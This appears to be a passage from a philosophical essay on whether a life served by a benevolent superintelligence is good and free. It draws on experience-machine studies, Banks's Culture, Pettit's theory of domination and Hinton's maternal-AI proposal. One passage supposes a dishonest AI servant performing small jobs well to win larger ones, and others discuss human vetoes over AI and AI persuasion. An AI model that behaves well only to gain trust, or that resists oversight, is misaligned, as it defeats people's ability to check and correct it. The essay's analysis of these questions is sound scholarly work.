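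The prison result shows very little, because almost anyone would go to great lengths to stay out of prison. The Monaco result is more surprising, but the philosopher Basil Smith suggested in 2011 that the students need not have been irrational. Someone who leaves the machine loses her home and everyone she has ever known, and a large bank balance in Monaco may not make up for that. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, adds that De Brigard only reversed the bias, since the machine is the status quo in his story.

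Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose the machine or reality for good. Of 82 people, 54.5% said the machine would be best for him, about 40 percentage points more than had chosen it in Nozick's version. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) attributes 16 points of the difference to removing distracting details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and another 12 to splitting Boris's past evenly.

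Rowland objected that Boris's life in the machine is also much more fun, so a person could recommend it to him and still think that reality has some value, just less than the extra pleasure. He rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people recruited online told Boris to choose reality. They couldn't answer that it made no difference, which is the answer a hedonist would want to give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake. Rowland replies that he asked people to explain their answers, and that only one of the 73 thought the choice made no difference.

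Making the two lives equally pleasant creates a further problem, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the "freebie problem" in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*. If choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, even someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters may as well choose it. So Rowland's result probably shows that most people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much. Weijers's result suggests that a large enough increase in pleasure would outweigh reality for about half of them.

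Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much with these judgments. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the story. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had misread or resisted some part of the story.

The most useful experiments for thinking about a served life are those that don't put the person in a tank. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less disruptive offers, including a pill that gives pleasant experiences and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. They found that 29% of people would accept the machine and 53% the experience pill. Someone who takes the experience pill still lives among real things and real people, and gives up only the feelings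 that would have suited her situation. The functioning pill is closer to the transformation machine, because it makes a person more capable and then leaves her to act for herself.

People also seem to value reality partly because the people they love are in it. In newer tests, Weijers asked 140 Americans to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine, and 42% thought it would be best for them to accept. He then asked another 101 people to imagine the same offer after all their family and friends had gone into machines of their own. The participants would never see them again, but in the machine they would experience life with improved versions of them. In this group, 68% thought they should accept.

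None of these researchers asked about the result machine, so the experiments don't directly show whether people would mind having everything done for them. They do suggest that people would accept a life of being served more easily than the tank. A woman whose superintelligence cooks, cleans and cures her illnesses still has her husband's company, but if she became far more intelligent herself, she might no longer enjoy it much.

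### A society of served people

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks spent much of his career imagining such a life. His science-fiction novels describe the Culture, a civilisation of about thirty trillion people. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, treats the Culture as liberalism taken as far as it will go. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the Culture's starships and larger habitats. Machines with no consciousness do the dull work, and nobody needs money. People live in excellent health for 350 to 400 years, and most have glands in their brains that release pleasant drugs on command.

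The Culture is much closer to Nozick's result machine than to his experience machine. A citizen who wants something asks a Mind, which provides or arranges it. Unlike people in an experience machine, citizens know where they are and can go where they like.

Banks saw the difficulty himself. In *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel, the only desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless. It meets that desire through a section called Contact, which finds less advanced civilisations and tries to improve them, sometimes secretly. These good works are the Culture's only justification for the pleasant lives of everyone else.

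### "The humans need to be needed"

Yudkowsky thinks this remedy fails. His essay *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008) treats the Culture as the fictional utopia to beat, and begins with some lesser complaints. The Culture's people have elaborate games but few challenges with lasting consequences. They rarely have to rely on their own strength, since a Mind will always help. They also don't become more intelligent as they age, and they choose to die after four centuries. Yudkowsky suspects these two facts are connected.

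Yudkowsky's main complaint about the Culture is that the Minds have taken over the role of main character. He compares them to Aslan, the great lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia. In that story, four children arrive in a country ruled by a witch and help Aslan defeat her. But Aslan musters the armies before the children arrive, defeats the witch himself, and has no obvious use for them. Yudkowsky thinks the story would make more sense without the lion.

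Yudkowsky then asks his readers whether they wouldn't prefer the same technology, health, wealth and freedom with no Minds above them. Some will answer that the choice is unreal, because such wealth couldn't exist without the Minds. He replies that in that case the Minds are a drawback people accept to get the wealth. He wants people to grow into Minds themselves, so he isn't calling for a permanent ban on greater minds.

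The central step in Yudkowsky's argument is that the Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". Contact can't meet this need for long, because once there is nobody left to save, people who found their meaning in saving others will have nothing to live for. If the Culture's pleasant life is good enough to justify itself, it doesn't need the good works as an excuse, and if it isn't, the life itself ought to change. The Minds could also do the good works faster and better. Yudkowsky rejects "cute little roles" that greater minds hand out so that people can feel they matter.

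He concludes that designers should either keep superintelligences off the humans' playing field or give human-level minds different emotions. He prefers the first option for people already alive. They would grow at a "eudaimonic rate", his phrase for the pace at which a life goes best, and would later decide for themselves what other minds to create. New people might start out as powerful Minds, or with emotions that didn't leave them feeling overshadowed.

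In the meantime, Yudkowsky would still allow a superintelligence, provided it had no subjective experience and was not a person. This would settle the complaint about main characters, since people don't feel upstaged by a tool, but not obviously the complaint about usefulness. A doctor whose patients all recover overnight has nothing to do, whether or not the machine that cured them is conscious. To leave her a job, the machine would have to hold back, and some of her patients would stay ill longer than necessary. Yudkowsky says that people in need of rescue should get it as fast as possible, so his arrangement seems to work best for tasks where nobody suffers from a delay, such as proving theorems or designing cathedrals.

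A reader who commented on the essay argued that, out of six billion people, at least one would want to become a Mind immediately and could then make everybody else's efforts unnecessary. Preventing this would mean limiting one person's intelligence because others were not ready for it, which the reader thought an odd moral position. Enforcing the limit would also require something more powerful than any of them.

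Talk of main characters is ambiguous too, although it fits the books. Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, says that machines are the protagonists of *Excession*, and quotes the critic David Pattie, who says that its main plot takes place over the humans' heads. Outside the books, hardly anyone is a main character in history even now. A bus driver has no more influence on interest rates or peace treaties than a Culture citizen has on the Minds, but she can still be the main character in her own life. Under the Minds, she would lose the knowledge that people like her are deciding the large questions. Some people would mind that a great deal, though others have never thought about it.

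### Who needs whom

Another reader argued that greater minds would still have a use for people. Two countries can gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently than the other, and the reader thought it could likewise make sense for people to produce a few things and trade them with the Minds.

A third reader replied with a numerical example. Suppose that in a year a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, while a person can make only one of either. The person should make widgets, which raises total output slightly. But the matter in her body could have gone into a second Mind. Two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, whereas one Mind and one person could make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. A benevolent Mind would not take anyone apart to increase output, but a person who made only one widget a year would still find it hard to believe that anyone depended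 on her.

This example leaves out that people are often needed for who they are, not for what they produce. A boy in a school play wants his grandmother in the audience, and a more capable Mind couldn't take her place. As long as people love particular people, they will need one another regardless of skill. This is probably the best reply to the claim that service would leave everyone feeling useless, and Yudkowsky's essay doesn't address it.

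It is less secure than it looks, though. A superintelligence might also be a funnier friend, a more patient parent and a better listener than anyone the boy knows, and in time it might satisfy every human desire better than another human could. The boy could still want his grandmother at the play, but if he had spent every evening since birth with a perfect companion, he might not miss her much.

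The novella *Friendship Is Optimal* imagines one way around this. A superintelligence called CelestAI uploads people into a world of cartoon ponies and creates a circle of friends for each upload. The friends are people whose lives matter as much as the upload's own, but they exist only to be her ideal company. Their affection is real, so she really is needed. It is hard to say whether her role is an invented one. CelestAI arranged it but could not fill it in her place, because her friends want her. It is more troubling to ask whether creating people for that purpose is right.

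### The case for the Culture

Banks defended the Culture in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994). He agreed with Yudkowsky that people need to feel useful. People "hate to feel exploited, but they also hate to feel useless", he wrote, and a stable society has to balance freedom with the sense of contributing something. He thought that good design could achieve this. Where a factory needs intelligent supervision, for example, the Culture can adjust the amount so that there is enough for everyone who wants some.

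This is humane planning, but it comes very close to the invented roles that Yudkowsky complained of. If the number of supervisors depends on how many people want to supervise, the factory doesn't need most of them. Banks also says that Contact lets people feel "vicariously useful", which is weaker than being useful. Contact is a small part of the Culture, and the average citizen rarely meets one of its ships, so their share in its good works must be small and indirect, like a taxpayer's share in a foreign-aid budget.

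Banks's better argument is that nothing in the Culture is compulsory. Some citizens choose biological immortality, and others have their personalities copied into AIs. Anyone may leave for a society with more struggle in it, though they lose the Culture's technology. People's choices have also changed over thousands of years. In some periods many of them joined themselves closely to machines, and in others they altered their genes heavily. Banks calls their present, more ordinary form a fashion that will probably pass. If nearly everyone could grow and most prefer not to, their preference is some evidence that a served life is good enough.

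Another comment on *Amputation of Destiny* points out that advanced civilisations in Banks's universe commonly "sublime", or pass into a higher and incomprehensible form of existence, and that the Culture is one of the few that could do so and hasn't. Anyone who strongly disliked being served would have left long ago. The contentment of those who remain therefore shows that this life suits them, but not that it would suit the people who left.

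Banks also believed that a free society would notice if something had gone wrong. Citizens of the Culture can drug themselves at will, so a population that spent most of its time intoxicated would know something was badly wrong with reality and could try to fix it. People might also recognize uselessness as a problem if enough of them complained of it. But the Culture is fictional, and Banks could make its citizens as happy as he liked. He admitted that he had written about a species with no real greed, stupidity or bigotry.

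### Protection from one another

The reader who proposed trade with the Minds also made a different argument for service, based on human vices. Ambitious humans have always wrecked their own civilisations in pursuit of power and glory, the reader argued, so the Culture's people do need the Minds. Without something like them, a few such people would eventually take over.

Banks gives several examples of this protection. Anyone who commits murder is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows the murderer for life to prevent another killing. People who crave power usually end up playing very complicated games. If one of them acquires a starship and tries to become a god on a backward planet, Contact follows and prevents any harm.

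The argument weakens Yudkowsky's comparison between the Culture and the same Culture without Minds, since the second might not last a century. But it doesn't show that anyone needs the humans, just as being protected by the police doesn't make a person useful to them. The argument is also stronger if people grow than if they stay human. A tyrant with an ordinary brain eventually dies and can be in only one place, while a tyrant who had grown into a Mind might have neither weakness. If everyone is free to grow, people may need a powerful guardian more than ever, at least until they have all grown wiser as well. Yudkowsky's unconscious superintelligence could presumably be that guardian without becoming anyone's rival.

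### Changing the need instead of meeting it

If people suffer because greater minds overshadow them, designers could remove the suffering by changing the people. Yudkowsky allows this for new minds, and it seems harmless enough there, because someone created with no wish to be important hasn't lost anything. Plenty of people are already fairly close to that. Members of a village choir, for example, keep meeting to sing even though they know a recording of a professional choir would sound better.

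One commenter proposed the reverse, in which existing people could keep their ambitions while a superintelligence surrounded them with new people who cared little about status and would happily look up to them. Both plans leave present people as they are, but in the commenter's plan the new people exist largely to admire them, and some would value the admiration less once they knew that.

Altering people who already have the need is harder to justify. A retired surgeon who misses being useful could ask her superintelligence to take the feeling away, and afterwards she would live happily without it. A hedonist would call that a cure. An objective-list theorist would say that she had already lost her achievements and has now also lost the ability to notice the loss. Desire theorists could take either view, depending on whether they judge by what she wanted before the change or what she wants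 after it.

The surgeon would also have used a kind of transformation machine to make being served bearable. If she is willing to change her mind that much, it is fair to ask why she shouldn't instead become able to do something her superintelligence can't do for her. She might answer that she wants to keep her mind roughly the size it is, and that losing one painful feeling is a much smaller change than becoming a Mind. The Culture's people have accepted thousands of genetic alterations, including calluses that form without blisters, but in Banks's account they still want to feel useful.

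### Personal superintelligence

In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised a version of service that was supposed to avoid this problem. *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement under his name, says that superintelligence is "now in sight". According to Zuckerberg, others in the industry want to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". Meta instead wants to give everyone a superintelligence of their own, to use for whatever they value.

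Zuckerberg says that personal superintelligence would help people achieve their goals, create what they want to see in the world, experience any adventure, be better friends and grow into the people they aspire to be. These benefits are largely what Nozick's three machines offer. A result machine would create what people want to see in the world, and a transformation machine would turn them into the people they aspire to be. "Any adventure" could mean a real expedition or a simulated one, which an experience machine would provide.

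The growth he has in mind is moderate at most. A person with Meta's glasses might become better read, fitter or kinder, but the superintelligence would remain in the device, and nothing in the statement suggests that the wearer would become superintelligent. He is offering people a service, which differs from the dole in that each person directs it.

Giving the orders is worth something, because a man who directs his own superintelligence to restore the local canal has more say in the result than one who receives a monthly payment and a restored canal. But he may not have done much more of the work, and his neighbours need him no more than before, since they each have a superintelligence too. Zuckerberg points out that 200 years ago 90% of people were farmers, and that better technology has freed people for other pursuits. But many who left farming took jobs that other people still needed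 someone to do, such as nursing, teaching and driving trains, and a superintelligence could do those jobs too.

Whether a personal superintelligence would leave its owner feeling useless may depend on how it helps. If she asks for a dinghy, it could deliver one by lunchtime, or it could teach her to cut a straight plank and let her ruin a few as she learns. The second is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted when he complained that the Minds never tell anyone to work something out alone. The statement is compatible with both. A customer who can choose each time may well want to learn in general, but still ask for the finished boat on most days.

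## Freedom under a benevolent superintelligence: the comparison with pets

If a woman builds her own dinghy without her superintelligence's help, she can't complain that it is living her life for her. But if it is powerful enough to run her society, it could presumably also stop her from sailing, and she might have no way to resist. One tradition in political philosophy holds that being subject to such power would make her unfree, even if the superintelligence never used it.

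In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, warned that if computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, welcomed the idea in 2015, saying that people want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, uses an analogy to explain why it matters whether Wozniak is right. Most people will board a plane that might crash, because they expect to land safely. But if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they would refuse to board without asking about the odds of a crash. Similarly, if the best possible outcome of building a superintelligence is that people become its pets, and that outcome is bad, people can reject the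 project without working out how likely the worse outcomes are.

### What domination is

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that it would be bad to be a superintelligence's pet, however kind the owner. He relied on the republican theory of freedom. Philip Pettit has done the most to revive this theory, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the movement he helped to start treats domination as the primary political evil. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) traces the idea to the Romans, who thought a slave was unfree however much latitude his master allowed him.

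Under the three conditions Pettit gave in 1997, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in some of the other's choices. In his 2026 paper, he counts it as interference to remove an option, replace it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten any of these. Lying to a sailor about the weather to keep her ashore is therefore interference, as is sinking her boat.

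Interference is arbitrary when the person it affects has no control over it. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. At election time, the employer lets her say whatever she likes, but she can say it only because he is willing. On the more familiar view of freedom, known as negative liberty, she is free as long as nobody stops her, but Pettit considers her unfree because she depends on her employer's goodwill.

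The third condition limits the theory to certain choices. A flatmate who could hide your biscuits has a little power over you, but hardly enough to make you a slave. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it extends to the basic liberties, which include speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. A superintelligence able to run a society could presumably interfere with all of these.

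### Why kindness might not be enough

Luck sets out Sparrow's argument as three premises and a conclusion:

- We should want to be free.
- If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
- If we should not want anything to dominate us, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
- So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. One objection is that a friendly superintelligence would interfere only for people's own good. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Pettit similarly argues that a horse isn't free even if its rider lets it wander where it likes, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

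In a friendlier arrangement, the superintelligence would ask people what they want and then carry out their decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Rulers have to justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who remain unconvinced have to be able to stop them, if necessary by overthrowing them. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any human attempt to limit its power. If so, people could argue with it but could not stop it if it ignored them.

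Sparrow's last piece of evidence is what Pettit calls the eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, even if some are much richer than others. Sparrow thinks nobody could do this with a superintelligence, because people would not be its equals. He expects them to pander to it, as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them.

The comparison with pets is the weakest part of his case. As Pettit now states the test, a person is free only if the other party's power to interfere gives them no good reason for fear or deference. Being less intelligent isn't such a reason. A patient may defer to a brilliant surgeon about her gallstones and still look him in the eye, since the law prevents him from operating without her consent. Pandering to a really friendly superintelligence would also be pointless, because a good guardian looks after the people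 in her care whether or not they flatter her.

But the law protects the surgeon's patient, and it is hard to see what would similarly protect people from a superintelligence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligence with limited powers of government and reaches a similar conclusion to Sparrow's. When an existing institution dominates people, republicans recommend reforming it by replacing officials, narrowing its mandate or strengthening oversight. A central bank, for example, can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators can change its mandate, and occasionally do. Rost argues that these remedies don't work when the domination comes from a gap in ability. A formal power to overrule the superintelligence would mean little if nobody could use it. He also says that Pettit's theory assumes rulers and ruled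 have roughly comparable minds, so applying it to a superintelligence will probably require new theory.

Rost considers the objection that no mind far above the human level could pass a test taken from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test. Central banks, for example, largely meet its accountability requirement. This shows that the test distinguishes between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could ever pass it. By his own account, a superintelligence would fail on domination however the arrangement was designed. Someone who doubts that freedom requires comparable minds therefore has little reason to change her view.

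### Would God dominate us too?

Luck responds to Sparrow by replacing "a friendly superintelligence" with "God" in the argument. The conclusion becomes that we should not want God to exist. Many people would find that hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would be glad to be wrong.

Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being. Such a being must also be perfectly good, because he would know which actions are best and nothing irrational would divert him from doing them. He need not be the God of the Old Testament, who played a part in the deaths of Job's children. He might never intervene in the world, but Luck's argument requires only that he could.

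Luck then finds that each of Sparrow's reasons applies equally to God. God's interference would be benevolent, but people could not control it. He might consult them first, but they could not overthrow him if they disliked the result. They would fail the eyeball test even more badly than they would with a superintelligence. So anyone who wants a perfectly good God to exist must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

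That would not persuade everyone. Some people would be relieved to learn that there is no God, for much the reason Sparrow gives, and they can accept both conclusions. Others may want God to exist because he would bring, for example, justice for the dead. They may accept losing freedom in return, but they would still agree with Sparrow that it is a loss. People can also decide whether to build a superintelligence but not whether God exists, so someone could accept living under God and still think it foolish to build a superintelligence.

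Luck also rejects the premise that we should want to be free, at least without qualification. He asks readers to compare two futures. In both, people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves, become decadent and decide to protect their luxury by pre-emptively attacking every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In the first future, the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, it can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though people in it have a master.

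Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free" rather than maximally free, meaning that they should have as much freedom as possible while a suitable guardian can still interfere when it is right to do so. The guardian must also count the loss of freedom against interfering. For example, Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette.

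Luck's second future is a better example, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. Republicans have never objected to stopping people from committing atrocities. They want the people subject to that power to share control of it, as citizens share control of the police. Luck has to imagine a humanity so corrupt that its own laws would be useless. In that case, an independent guardian does seem preferable, and it also prevents people from dominating the aliens. It doesn't follow that the guardian should have the same power over a retired couple who want to move to Portugal. Luck would say that a good guardian would leave them alone, but the guardian would still decide when to interfere, and the couple would have to trust its judgment.

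Luck and Sparrow are closer than they first appear. Luck agrees that people would lose some freedom, and he isn't particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of guardian. Sparrow regards the prospect of becoming an AI's pets as a threat, but he allows that people may sometimes have reason to agree to it. They disagree mainly about how bad it is to have a master who never does anything wrong.

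Theories of well-being differ on that. Suppose two women lead identical lives, but only one has a superintelligence that could prevent her from leaving home. It never does, and she never thinks about it. A hedonist would say they are equally well off. A desire theorist would say the woman with the superintelligence is worse off only if she wants not to depend on anyone's permission. An objective-list theorist could say she is worse off regardless, provided freedom from domination is on the list. Pettit says people can be dominated without knowing it, so he would count her as unfree. Even so, she could have a better life than anyone alive today.

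### A servant that cannot want to harm us

Sparrow admits that a superintelligence built so that it could never want to hurt anyone would push republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He still thinks that a machine that merely never wants to harm people would dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. To leave people free, it would have to be unable to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine, or that a mind with such limits on its desires would really be an agent.

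Luck has a good answer to the doubt about agency. Most people can't genuinely want to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents. Theologians don't usually deny that God is an agent on the grounds that he can't want anything immoral. So a superintelligent servant might be an agent even if it couldn't want to harm us.

It is harder to say whether such a servant would dominate us. A country's laws might let husbands lock up their wives, and one husband might be too gentle ever to do it. Republican political theorists would say that his wife is unfree because she depends on his character. Most readers will probably agree, but partly because husbands can change. He could take to drink or fall under the influence of a cruel brother. If nothing could change him, it is less clear what she lacks, apart from the legal standing that women in other countries have.

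*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about the human power to override an AI, discusses a related thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Someone makes a choice while another person stands ready to force the same choice if necessary. The other person never has to act, and so doesn't reduce the chooser's responsibility. The paper argues, on behalf of Pettit's theory, that unused power can still reduce freedom, because "what matters is whose work the idleness is". On this view, people are free if they have themselves made sure that nobody interferes, but not if nobody interferes only because a stronger party is kind.

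That only partly helps with the incorruptible servant. The engineers who built it could claim that its restraint was their work, especially if they could still alter it, but their great-grandchildren could not, because they would inherit a servant whose character other people had fixed long ago. If the engineers had misunderstood what was good for people, the mistake might be impossible to correct. Sparrow similarly worries that locking in a machine's motives increases the risk that its fixed idea of our interests will differ from our own.

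A servant that can't want to harm people may still want to interfere with them a great deal. Out of concern, it could lock up someone's whisky, cancel their climbing trip or hide a letter from a lover it considers unsuitable. To avoid dominating people, it would have to be unable to want to overrule them about their own lives, which is a much stricter limit. A servant with that limit could still prevent murder under laws that people had made, and it would be much more like a civil servant than a pet owner. But people might not be able to confirm that it had the limit, because they would have to check a mind more intelligent than their own.

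A reliable human veto over the servant might solve the problem of domination for people but create it for the servant. *The Veto Variable* notes that a power to stop an AI at any time and for any reason is the kind of arbitrary power that republicans condemn. If domination could wrong the servant, people would have become its masters.

### Mothers and babies

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has proposed a warmer comparison, in which AI would protect people as a mother protects her baby. At a conference in August 2025, he said that people should stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it a "maternal instinct" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He later told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months.

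Hinton argues that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. When the baby cries, the mother gets up. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he told a festival in Tenerife that a maternal instinct could last even in an AI able to rewrite its own code. A tired mother may wish she could sleep through the crying, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows her baby would suffer.

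Critics doubt that anyone could build this. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that mothers often learn to bond with their babies over time, and questions whether a maternal instinct exists. According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human mothering depends on chemistry and physiology that computers don't have. TechCentral.ie also reports that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

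Only Li's objection bears on freedom. Hinton is mainly trying to keep people alive, and a devoted mother would be better than an indifferent machine. But a baby has influence over its mother rather than control in Pettit's sense. Its crying works only because she cares, and she decides what it needs. If it crawls towards the stairs, she picks it up even if it protests.

Few people think she wrongs the baby by doing so. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some power to dominate their children, since without it children would lose adequate care and intimacy with their parents. Parents should still choose the least dominating way to raise them. Luck takes this as evidence that domination is sometimes permissible. He says someone could go further and argue that humans, like children, are too immature to govern themselves, but he doesn't make that argument.

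Gheaus's defence works for children partly because they can't yet run their own lives. It would not excuse a mother who kept the same control over a healthy thirty-year-old son, even if she were much wiser. We let eighteen-year-olds leave home because they can manage tolerably well, not because they are as clever as their parents. By that standard, a good AI mother should stop supervising most human adults straight away.

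Growing up also changes the balance of power. A thirty-year-old son is strong enough to leave home, and the law is on his side if his mother tries to stop him. Adults with an AI mother would be competent but still as powerless as babies. Hinton stated on a slide at a talk in Toronto that AI should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. If that potential stops at the present human level, people will never outgrow the AI mother's power. But if enhancement is possible, the limit isn't fixed, and a mother who wanted her children to become independent might help them pass it.

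### Equals or new masters

Republican freedom gives people a reason to become the machines' peers, as Chalmers preferred. If people became as capable as the superintelligence, they could contest its decisions, and neither side would have to rely on the other's kindness. This reason doesn't depend on whether posthuman music is better than Mozart, and it applies even to someone who is delighted with a life of being served.

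But growth would free a person from the superintelligence only if she came close to matching it. Suppose a woman becomes a thousand times as capable as her neighbours, while the superintelligence remains a million times as capable as they are. It could still overrule her, so she would have gained very little freedom. She could now overrule her neighbours, who would have two masters instead of one. She might deceive them without their noticing or buy up everything they needed, and both would count as interference on Pettit's account.

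A human who became superintelligent might be a kind master to everyone else, but by Sparrow's reasoning that wouldn't make them free. There is also little reason to expect her to be safer than a machine that engineers had designed to be friendly, because she would start with ordinary human envy and ambition, and nobody would have built her to look after other people. In Banks's Culture, some citizens want to be worshipped on a backward planet, but the Minds don't.

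Her neighbours might also resent subordination, which means standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Niko Kolodny, the philosopher who asked why people shouldn't chafe at human limits, thinks this is a more serious evil than domination. As Pettit explains Kolodny's view, a person can be subordinate because someone else has power over her, because others have more power than she does, or because they enjoy higher status for no good reason. Only individual, natural persons can stand in this relation. If Kolodny is right, a superintelligent machine could not make anyone an inferior in this sense, but an enhanced sister-in-law could. Many people would probably feel the difference, just as they mind losing at chess to a relative more than to a computer.

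On Kolodny's account, as Pettit presents it, the enhanced woman could presumably undo the subordination by refusing to use or endorse her greater power, and her neighbours could undo it by refusing to submit. Neither refusal would remove the domination, which remains as long as she has the power and knows it.

Things would go better if everyone grew at about the same pace. Nobody would have a great advantage, and enhanced people could make and enforce laws among themselves much as people do now. Pettit doesn't require complete protection from others for freedom. He thinks social norms or the prospect of being shunned can sometimes be enough to restrain the powerful, and both work best among people who need one another's good opinion.

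Some people won't want to grow. A man who loves his garden and his ordinary friends would have to choose between becoming a mind he has no wish to be and living among people who could overrule him whenever they liked. The law could protect him, but only enhanced people would be able to enforce it against other enhanced people. He might get a vote, and they might honour it for centuries, but he would have no way of making them do so. If he enhanced himself only to avoid this, he would be doing it in self-defence rather than from any wish to grow.

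Sparrow avoids the choice by recommending that people reconsider whether to do AI research at all if it really could lead to superintelligence. His argument seems to apply equally to enhancing a few people that far, because they would have the same power over everyone else. A consistent follower of Sparrow would therefore reject service and accept growth only if it were nearly universal, which would be very hard to arrange without forcing it on people like the gardener.

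## Consenting to and checking a servant more intelligent than oneself

Anyone who stays human and accepts a superintelligence's care, as the gardener might, will have to let it do things they don't understand. People already do this when they have an operation. A woman with gallstones lies unconscious while a surgeon she has only recently met cuts her open, and few people think her foolish, because she agreed to it beforehand. Perhaps consent like hers is also enough for a life of being served. That depends on what medicine requires of her and on how far other people protect her from a bad surgeon.

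### What a patient has to be able to do

In 1988, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out four abilities that a patient needs to give valid consent. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* lists them as the abilities to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate one's situation and its likely consequences, and reason about the information.

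*Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease* describes an interview that clinicians use to measure these abilities. To show understanding, the woman with gallstones would repeat in her own words the surgeon's explanation that he will take out her gallbladder, that the pain should stop, and that there is a small risk of damage to a nearby duct. She would show appreciation by acknowledging that all this applies to her and that the operation might help. She would show reasoning by comparing the operation with living on a dull diet and thinking of a consequence the surgeon didn't mention, such as missing her niece's wedding. Finally, she would state her choice and explain how she reached it. She could score the maximum 20 points without being able to find a gallbladder on a diagram.

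Stating a choice is the easiest part of consenting. Most of the Alzheimer's patients in *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* could say which treatment they wanted, but they scored poorly on understanding and comparing the alternatives. So valid consent also requires understanding and comparing the options, though not medical expertise.

By this standard, a person of ordinary intelligence could consent to a superintelligence's help. *The combined supported decision making model* recommends that in psychiatry, helpers first give a patient whatever assistance she needs to decide, and that doctors assess her capacity only if she still seems unable to. A superintelligence might be better at giving this assistance than any previous helper. It could explain a new treatment to a retired postwoman by comparing it to a sorting office, and keep trying until she understood.

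But the interview tests only the patient, not whether the surgeon told her the truth. If the surgeon had invented her gallstones, she could repeat his lies accurately, apply them to herself, weigh them sensibly and still score 20.

### What protects the surgeon's patient

A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another one, who trained elsewhere and gains nothing by agreeing with the first. Someone who doubts a superintelligence could ask a second one, but it might be a copy of the first, and asking it would then be much like asking the same surgeon twice. Even if a rival company built the second superintelligence, it might gain more by siding with the first than with the person asking.

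She can also look at the surgeon's record. She may not know good stitching from bad, but she can understand that he has removed 900 gallbladders and that four of those patients had serious complications. A superintelligence could build a similar record for routine work. But people would most want its judgment on things that nobody has tried before, and some of those, such as redesigning a country's economy, can't be repeated 900 times. Its good behaviour in small jobs would also be weaker evidence than the surgeon's, because a dishonest servant that hoped for larger jobs would do the small ones well.

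Finally, the surgeon may be brilliant at operating but no more persuasive than the patient's sister, who can come to the appointment. Some tests of capacity, according to *Assessment of decisional capacity*, consider whether a patient distrusts the medical staff. Great distrust of a surgeon can be a symptom of illness. A fair amount of distrust of a superintelligence might be sensible, if a person could maintain it while the superintelligence was talking to her.

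### How persuasive AI already is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. For comparison, some participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

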